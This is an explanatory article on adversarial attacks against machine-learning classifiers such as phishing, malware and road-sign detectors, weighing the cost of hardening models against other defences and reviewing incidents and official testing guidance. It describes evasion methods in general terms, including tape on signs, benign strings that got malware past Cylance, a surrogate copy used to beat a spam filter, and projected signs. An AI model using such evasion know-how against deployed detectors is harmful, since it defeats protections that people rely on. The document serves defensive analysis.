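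People who attack machine-learning systems for gain seem to prefer crude methods. Those who stream boxing matches illegally, for instance, crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind the result. Apruzzese and colleagues examined about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

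Skilled people can also attack a model without an optimisation algorithm. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the query counts were a poor measure of how long the work took.

Attackers might still automate the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that someone without gradients could try random changes and keep the best, as several of the query attacks on images do.

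#### When hardening a model pays

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the question into a calculation. A hardened model resists attacks better but usually makes more ordinary mistakes. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of an error under attack relative to an ordinary error. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and training costs are left out, their equation implies that hardening pays only if the loss of accuracy is smaller than

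kpA / (1 − p + kp).

If a model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacked and all errors are equally serious, hardening can lower accuracy by up to 0.95 percentage points and still be worthwhile. Attacks on road signs are almost certainly far rarer. If one sign in a million carried an adversarial sticker and an error there were 1,000 times as serious as an ordinary one, the limit would be about 0.1 points. If it were a million times as serious, because ordinary errors are harmless and this one kills someone, the limit would be over 47 points. Nobody knows how often road signs are attacked (p) or how serious the resulting errors are relative to ordinary ones (k), so the formula mainly shows which facts the disagreement depends on.

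Raff and colleagues conclude that before hardening a model against attacks, most companies should first try cheaper protections, such as restricting who can query it or checking a random sample of its decisions. They make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models become part of other firms' products. They found hardening most useful where the attacker can take a product apart and study its model, as someone who buys a car may be able to do.

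#### The case for worst-case tests

Testing a model against the strongest attacker takes much less work than hardening it, and it can reveal a weakness that needs no expertise to exploit. McAfee's researchers started with a computed attack and simplified it to a strip of black tape that anyone could have put on the sign. They might never have tried tape if they hadn't computed the attack first.

In eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, the head of an AI laboratory at the car parts maker ZF similarly argues that good protection requires knowing exactly how attackers work. His laboratory therefore simulates attacks on a current sign-recognition system.

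Both arguments are sound, but they support different decisions. Real attackers use crude methods, which is a reason not to give up much everyday accuracy for protection against rare stickers. The test is still worth running, as long as the tester also tries a bag, a strip of tape and a forged sign.

### Recorded incidents

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the view that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it reports no new search.

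Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In the case with the largest loss, fraudsters obtained $77 million by getting past a Chinese tax office's face recognition. They imitated live people with stolen photographs and deepfakes, not an adversarial pattern. The only printed pattern among the eight, a hat sticker that hinders face recognition, came from an academic experiment.

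The closest matches were in software. Researchers got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text from its list of harmless programs. Others evaded a commercial spam filter by building a copy of it, developing an attack on the copy, and using that attack on the real filter. Both groups reported the weaknesses to the companies.

The lack of road incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. A driver whose car misreads a sign may blame the software, and whoever removes the sticker may take it for graffiti. Investigators would need both the sticker and the car's camera images to establish the cause. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) counted 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in the car industry between February 2024 and March 2025, according to heise online's *BSI: "Digital attack surfaces in the automotive sector are rapidly expanding"*. Most required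 physical access to the vehicle or being close to it, for example to use its Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, so having to be near the car does not make an attack unrealistic.

### Official testing guidance

The BSI has worked on tests for AI in cars for several years. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (December 2022) described suitable standards and methods for AI-specific risks as "still missing", and the project developed general requirements and test tools as a first step. In January 2025, the agency took a technical guideline to the United Nations working party that prepares rules for automated vehicles. As its title indicates, BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) covers both setting security requirements and testing them in practice. It is not a binding vehicle regulation.

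BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* includes a threat that sticker tests can miss. An attacker can project a road sign onto a building or show one on an electronic billboard, and a camera will record it much like a metal sign. The model recognises the sign correctly, so hardening the model would not help. The car has to use context to work out that the sign does not apply.

GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), a set of slides from a standards association, proposes evaluating the AI application with SESIP, a security certification scheme for connected devices. The evaluation would cover the model and its weights, the processing before and after it, its interfaces and how it receives updates. That is broader than most academic tests, which examine only the model. But a certificate for one component in one configuration would not show whether the car brakes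 in time, so testers would still have to try the printed sign on the whole vehicle.
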